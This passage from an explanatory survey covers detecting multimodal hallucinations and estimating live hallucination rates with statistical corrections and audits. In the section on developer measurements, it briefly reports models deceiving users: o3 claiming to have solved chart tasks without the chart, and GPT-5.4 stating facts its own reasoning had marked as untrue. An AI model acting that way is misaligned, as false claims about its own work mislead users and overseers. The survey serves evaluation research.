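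These figures come from different subsets of the data, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the methods that examine the input and those that compare answers is large. Comparing answers can miss a plausible but invented finding when the model repeats it every time. On one set of chest X-ray questions, the CLIP method did no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another one (AUROC 0.50).

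The full system works with closed models because it needs only their answers. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 answered about 97 percent of the questions with missing or wrong images without expressing uncertainty, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 76 percent. These rates include answers that correctly described the wrong image. The full system let through answers to only about 9 percent of these questions with GPT-5.4 and 8 percent with Claude Opus 4.8. But the published accuracy figures imply that it may also have rejected up to 28 percent of the right images with GPT-5.4 and 22 percent with Claude Opus 4.8. That would be a serious drawback in ordinary use, where nearly all images are the right ones.

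Retraining the model is an alternative to detecting its hallucinations. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline to answer when the image was black or was the wrong one, and compared this approach with eight published detectors. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including those of two of the detectors.

| Method | Invalid images answered | Valid images refused | Correct answers on valid images |
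|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Probe in the style of HALP | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |

The original model answered 55.2 percent of the valid questions correctly, so all three methods lowered that share considerably. A detector can only discard answers, whereas retraining can also change them. Wrong images from the same field remained the main problem after retraining. On a separate test, the retrained versions of this model still answered an average of 24 percent of the questions paired with such images, compared with 0.4 percent of those paired with black images.

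A model may also ignore an image that is present. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, treated an answer as suspect if the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the image. This comparison is possible with a closed model, but it can also flag correct answers that are easy to guess without the image, such as that a banana is yellow. The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the result from the model's hidden states. On balanced pairs of examples, a simple linear probe was right 72 percent of the time for a model with two billion parameters and 61 percent for one with 32 billion. Probes that used the difference between two matched examples reached 92 and 77 percent, but someone checking a single answer has no matched example.

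### Errors in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write a series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) classified 55 percent of their errors on reasoning benchmarks as failures of visual perception and 33 percent as failures of logic.

Studies differ on how closely errors in the trace are linked to errors in the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found a correlation above 0.96 between the two hallucination rates, and *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that a hallucinated trace makes a hallucinated answer more likely. But *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak link between how faithful the steps were to the image and whether the answer was correct. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because a description can repeat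 an invented object from the trace, while a multiple-choice answer can be right even if a detail in the trace is wrong.

Models often fail to correct such errors themselves. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly and inserted a false statement about the image, such as a wrong wall color, at the start of the model's trace. On ordinary photographs, ten open models then reached the right answer 50 percent of the time on average, compared with 94 percent when the inserted sentence made no claim about the image. When a written description replaced the image, the models recovered from the false statement 86 percent of the time.

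The models that accepted the false statement still attended to the relevant object. A detector such as SVAR, which measures attention to the image, could therefore rate the statement as well supported. A separate verifier that receives only the image and one step at a time is more likely to catch the error, because the rest of the trace cannot bias it.

Uppaal and colleagues tested both approaches on traces from a seven-billion-parameter model. For steps that misdescribed the image, the best detector based on internal signals had an F1 of 25 percent, the model checking its own steps had 31 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a separate verifier had 98 percent. However, Claude 4 Sonnet produced the labels, so the 98 percent mostly measures agreement between two related models. Claude 4 Sonnet's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, so the verifier's true F1 is probably well below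 98 percent.

The detector was still useful for correcting traces. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step and the original model rewrote it, the share of unfaithful visual steps fell from 8.4 to 1.7 percent on one benchmark, again as judged by Claude 4 Sonnet. Final-answer accuracy, which does not depend on that judge, rose from 35.0 to 39.7 percent.

Better tests would need both correct and incorrect reasoning traces. *MMErroR* (2026) distinguishes errors of perception, knowledge, comprehension and logic, but contains only traces with errors, so it cannot measure false alarms. A detector also needs access to the trace. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for text models that needs both the visible reasoning steps and the model's hidden states. If a provider withholds both, users can check only the final answer.

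### Generated images

When a model generates an image from a text prompt, the detector checks the image for errors. TIFA (Hu et al., 2023) uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions. For "three red apples in a bowl next to a blue mug", these might include "How many apples are there?" and "What color is the mug?" Another model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt.

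The Davidsonian Scene Graph, which Cho and colleagues introduced the same year, records which questions depend on others. If the image has no mug, the question about the mug's color makes no sense, and the method does not count an answer to it as correct. VQAScore, a 2024 method by Lin and colleagues, scores an image by the probability of a "yes" answer to whether it shows what the prompt describes. Using this single question is simpler but doesn't identify which part of the prompt the image gets wrong.

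All three methods start from the prompt, so they can detect a missing mug but may overlook an added banana. Checking a caption has the opposite problem, because an added banana appears as a claim in the caption, while a missing mug isn't mentioned. *VIGIL* (2026), a dataset of errors in edited images, accordingly defines an omission as the absence of an object that the instructions explicitly require. Additions are harder to judge because prompts leave so much unspecified. For example, a table under the bowl would hardly be an error, even if the prompt didn't mention one.

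### OmniHallu: image, video and sound

OmniHallu applies claim checking to six tasks. Three concern text about an image, video or sound recording, and three concern images, videos or recordings generated from text. Half of the 10,000 test samples involve images, 30 percent video and 20 percent sound. People curated 4,000 of the samples, and models generated the other 6,000 for people to check.

Three annotators reviewed every sample, and Yang and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed, removing about 24 percent. The remaining samples are probably clearer than the answers a detector has to check in everyday use.

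For generated media, the system splits the prompt into claims and checks whether the output matches them, so, like TIFA, it can miss unrequested additions. For video, it turns each claim into a question, and three vision-language models answer it using the relevant parts of the recording. Three audio models check claims about sound. GPT-5.2 then weighs the models' votes and evidence.

The table shows macro-F1 in percent. The comparison method is UniHD with GPT-4.1 for images and a single open model that checks the claims for video and sound.

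| Task | OmniHallu with GPT-5.2 | OmniHallu with GPT-4.1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about images | 83.0 | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| Generated images | 81.8 | 76.8 | 78.5 |
| Text about video | 77.1 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| Generated video | 75.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Text about sound | 74.1 | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| Generated sound | 73.4 | 67.2 | 65.3 |

OmniHallu did slightly worse than UniHD on images when GPT-4.1 made the final decision, so its lead there seems to depend on the newer GPT-5.2. On video and sound, the GPT-4.1 version led by only 1 to 2 points, and the methods it was compared with used smaller models. In text about sound, even the GPT-5.2 version missed 28 percent of the hallucinated claims.

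The lower scores for sound may reflect the models used rather than any inherent difficulty in checking sound. Yang and colleagues note that the vision models they used are far larger than the audio models. In the 50 mistakes they examined for each task, the system confused the order of events in video, had trouble separating overlapping sources in sound recordings, and often missed small or partly hidden objects in images. Errors about relations were the hardest to detect, but the system's gain over the comparison methods was also largest for them, at 9.2 points on average. Checking one sample took about 15 seconds and cost about 12 cents, or about 6 seconds and 5 cents when a small verifier handled the clear cases.

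Longer captions of video with sound are difficult to test because a detail missing from the reference description may still be present in the recording (*Omni-Captioner*, 2025). A test based on such descriptions cannot reliably distinguish these details from invented ones.

### What closed models allow

If users can't access any of a commercial model's internal signals, they can still check its claims with other models, use a trained tagger, compare several answers or read an open model's signals instead.

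Most evidence on internal signals comes from fairly small open models. The HALP, EnsemHalDet and CADMP tests use models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* builds its test from five models with 3 to 8 billion. *Mirage Probes* includes a 32-billion-parameter model, but the simple probe did worse on it than on the smaller model. Even a provider with full access to a frontier model could not assume that published results would carry over.

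Tests on the frontier models of 2026, such as *MissingBench-Verified*, mostly measure the models' errors rather than a detector's ability to find them. In related tests, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders and another 500 that required unavailable tools, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the model's system card. Such prompts test whether a model invents missing input, but not whether it misreads an image it has received.

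The table compares the main families of detectors. "Separate models" includes verifiers, object detectors and image–text models such as CLIP. "Untested" means that no study of that family discussed so far measured the combination.

| | Separate models | Trained taggers | Repeated or altered runs | Internal signals and probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Attributes and relations | Tested, relations hardest | Tested | Only in mixed questions | Tested, mixed results |
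| World knowledge | Tested with web search | Few examples | Text models only | Tested, fairly weak |
| Misread text | Tested | Tested | Untested | Used to trace errors |
| Omissions | Need a list of expected content | Cannot mark them | Untested | Proposed in *PatchGate* |
| Missing or wrong image | Tested, good | Untested | Tested, poor | Tested, good on one model |
| Steps in reasoning traces | Tested with doubtful labels | Untested | Untested | Tested, poor |
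| Generated images | Tested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Video | Tested | Untested | Untested | Tested, no better than chance |
| Sound | Tested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Access needed | Input and output | Input and output | Output, sometimes probabilities or attention | Hidden states, attention or probabilities |

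## Estimating hallucination rates in use from flags and audits

A company that runs a detector on live traffic knows what share of answers the detector flags. That share is not the hallucination rate, because some flags are false alarms and some hallucinations go unflagged. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 claims were hallucinated, but the detector flagged 170.

### Correcting the flag rate

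Let π be the true hallucination rate and f the flag rate. Flags come from hallucinated answers that the detector catches and from correct answers that it flags by mistake, so

f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (f + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is common in medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges. With a flag rate of 17 percent, a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent,

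π = (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70 = 0.10.

Without the correction, progress is hard to see. If the true rate fell from 10 to 2 percent, the flag rate would fall only from 17 to 11.4 percent, because this detector flags a tenth of correct answers however good the model is. The flag rate overestimates the true rate when fewer than a third of answers are wrong and underestimates it when more are.

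The result depends heavily on the detector's measured accuracy. Suppose the developers tested the detector on sharp photographs, but users upload blurry ones, on which its specificity is only 85 percent. The same flag rate then gives

π = (0.17 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.03.

A five-point error in specificity changed the estimate from 3 to 10 percent. If the live specificity were 95 percent, the estimate would be 16 percent. Sensitivity matters much less here because few answers are hallucinated. The estimate would be 11.7 percent with a sensitivity of 70 percent, and 8.8 percent with a sensitivity of 90 percent.

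If people check 100 correct answers and the detector passes 90 of them, the margin of error on its specificity is about six points, so chance alone can cause a five-point error. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, an estimated hallucination rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 7.6 points with a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, and about 6.1 points with 175 correct and 25 hallucinated ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with around ten of each to find a good split.

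In one published use of the correction, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge's sensitivity was 87.1 percent and its specificity was 96.8 percent. With these values, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5 percent to about 2 percent but hardly changes a raw rate of 20 percent.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined text models that recommend items missing from a catalog. For films, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study therefore kept the raw rates as its main result. Its judge made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points.

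The correction fails if the detector flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handle transactions raised no flags in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so the corrected rate was zero or less. According to the paper, the sensitivity must also refer to the same unit as the flag rate, so a sensitivity measured on claims cannot be used to correct the share of flagged answers.

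*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, for example, the correction divides by 0.1, so a one-point change in the flag rate moves the estimate by ten points. A company can reuse one calibration set for several models only if the detector is equally accurate on all of them. Equal accuracy is doubtful for image descriptions, since CLIP's scores were better at ranking LLaVA-1.5's claims than Qwen2.5-VL's.

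All of these examples concern text, and comparable work on image hallucinations appears to be lacking.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a random sample of live answers that people have checked. It then uses the detector's flags on the remaining answers to make the estimate more precise. The basic estimator is

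estimate = flag rate among unchecked answers + (hallucination rate − flag rate) in the checked sample.

Suppose the detector flags 17 percent of 10,000 unchecked answers. People check another 400 answers and find that 36 of them, or 9 percent, are wrong. The detector flagged 64 of the 400, or 16 percent, including 29 wrong answers and 35 correct ones. The estimate is

17 + (9 − 16) = 10 percent.

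This method does not need estimates of sensitivity or specificity from another dataset, because the checked sample shows how the detector behaves on current traffic. If blurry photographs cause more false alarms, they do so among both checked and unchecked answers, and the extra flags cancel out on average.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies both flag rates by a weight λ. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the detector is biased, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as human checks alone. The table applies the methods to the example.

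| Method | Estimate | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human checks alone (λ = 0) | 9.0% | ±2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 10.0% | ±3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 0.4 | 9.4% | ±2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with accuracy measured on the same 400 answers | 10.4% | ±4.4 points |

Giving the flags full weight makes the estimate less precise than using human checks alone, because so many of the flags are false alarms. With a weight of 0.4, the flags improve precision as much as about 170 additional human checks would.

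The Rogan–Gladen correction is the least precise method here. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it can have higher variance, but they prefer it because it can remain unbiased when the calibration answers differ from the live ones, for example because developers deliberately collected extra hallucinations for calibration. It does not help if the detector's sensitivity or specificity has changed, as with the blurry photographs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) covers both methods for model judges.

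All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, but annotators often disagree, as they did in SHEEP. The company therefore needs rules, before an audit starts, for labeling hedged claims and claims that the image cannot confirm. Otherwise the estimate could change by several points depending on who does the checking, and the margins in the table do not include this variation.

### Checking unflagged answers too

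Reviewing only the flagged answers, as many companies might naturally do, gives a minimum hallucination rate but not the rate itself or the detector's sensitivity. Suppose reviewers check all 1,700 flagged answers out of 10,000 and find that 800 are wrong. The detector's precision is then 47 percent, and at least 8 percent of all answers are wrong. But the same review results are possible whether the 8,300 unflagged answers contain 200 errors or 3,200. With 200, the hallucination rate is 10 percent and the detector's sensitivity is 80 percent. With 3,200, the rate is 40 percent and the sensitivity is only 20 percent.

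An audit therefore needs a random sample from each group. If reviewers find 71 errors in 150 flagged answers and 6 errors in 250 unflagged ones, the estimated rate is

0.17 × 71/150 + 0.83 × 6/250 ≈ 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.

The margin is about 2.1 points, slightly better than the best result in the table for the same number of checks. The detector's sensitivity could be from about 65 to 90 percent, because its estimate is based on only six missed errors. Even if reviewers found no errors in 300 unflagged answers, up to about 1 percent of such answers could still be wrong.

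A practical audit could work as follows:

1. Save the original answers with their images and scores, including answers that the system later withheld or rewrote.
2. Draw random samples of flagged and unflagged answers at regular intervals. Sample photographs, documents and other kinds of image separately, since the detector may work better on some than on others.
3. Hide the flags from the reviewers. The labeling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, which the study lists as a source of bias towards that verdict.
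4. Weight each group by its share of the traffic, as in the calculation above, and report the margin of error with the rate.
5. Measure the detector's accuracy again after any change to the model, the detector or the threshold.

Regular sampling matters because rates change even when the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked several kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT from week to week. Rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of the variation during deployment.

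If serious errors are very rare, a random sample may contain none. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling likely failures more often and then correcting for this in the estimate. Auditors who choose each new batch based on what they found in the last one need special methods. Most prediction-powered work on AI evaluation assumes that earlier results do not influence the sampling, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

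### What developers have measured on real traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports factual error rates for models tested on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access looked for factual errors in the answers. The table shows the published rates, with all factual errors in the first column and only major ones in the second.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
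|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

These are the grader's raw rates. People who checked some of the claims agreed with the grader 75 percent of the time, and OpenAI reports that the grader was usually right when they disagreed. The rate of agreement does not separate false alarms from missed errors, so it is not enough to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. The comparison between the four models is more reliable than the rates themselves if the grader makes similar mistakes on each model.

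The card does not specify whether the prompts included images. Even if they did, the test was designed for factuality errors, and a web search cannot check what a user's own photograph shows. A separate test in the card uses benchmark questions about charts, with the charts removed, instead of user traffic. OpenAI classified 87 percent of o3's answers and 9 percent of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive, for instance because the model claimed to have solved a task that it could not solve without the chart.

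Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons, so their results are little evidence of how often models misread uploaded images. For GPT-5.4, their grader found "fabricated facts" in 322 of every 100,000 replies. This category is much narrower than hallucination, since it covers only information that the model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that the information is not true. Mistaking an apple for a pear would not count unless the model's reasoning had indicated that the fruit was not a pear.

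At such low rates, even a very accurate grader can be misleading. If its specificity were 99.7 percent, it would flag about 300 of every 100,000 correct replies, nearly as many as the 322 it found. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 system card that the grader for this category has lower precision.

None of these figures is a hallucination rate for answers about images. A company that wants that rate for its own product would have to run an audit like the one above.

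### Building benchmarks from flagged cases

Confirmed errors from live traffic make useful test items because they come from real images and questions. A developer can save the image and question, have people write down what a correct answer may and may not contain, and test every new model on the saved items. A person has to confirm each error first, because false alarms would otherwise enter the benchmark as errors.

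OpenAI already runs a similar test on conversations in which users reported factual errors. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two measures, whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first and significantly better on the second. The test also appears in OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The description of the test does not mention images, and the system card's separate tests of image input measure how models handle disallowed requests.

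OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are probably much higher than in ordinary use. Comparisons between models can also be biased. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On a benchmark built from the first model's errors, the first model would fail every item if it repeated its answers, while the second would fail only about 10 percent, even though the two are equally accurate. OpenAI collected its cases from users of earlier models, so this bias could explain part of a new model's advantage.

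A benchmark built from cases flagged by a detector underrepresents the errors that the detector tends to miss. Suppose half of a model's errors are invented objects and half are wrong relations, and the detector catches 90 percent of the invented objects and 30 percent of the wrong relations. Invented objects will then make up 75 percent of the benchmark. If a new model invents half as many objects but gets just as many relations wrong, its real errors fall by 25 percent, while its errors on the benchmark fall by 37.5 percent. Developers who rely on this benchmark would overestimate their progress and might neglect relations.

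Evidence from other kinds of misbehavior suggests that such selection matters. Williams and colleagues tested two ways of predicting whether disallowed content, such as hate speech, would become more or less common with a new model. One used prompts that had caused problems before, and the other had the new model write the next reply in a uniform sample of real conversations. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the problem prompts 7 times. Over all 27 cases the difference was smaller, with 20 correct predictions from the uniform sample and 16 from the problem prompts.

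Adding errors that reviewers find among unflagged answers in the random audit to the benchmark can reduce the bias. These errors get a higher weight because each represents many others that nobody checked. In the audit above, each of the 6 missed errors stands for about 33 answers, and each of the 71 flagged errors for about 11. It also helps to keep a separate set of randomly chosen answers, as SHEEP does, and to estimate the hallucination rate only from that set. The flagged cases are better for checking whether a new model repeats a known mistake.
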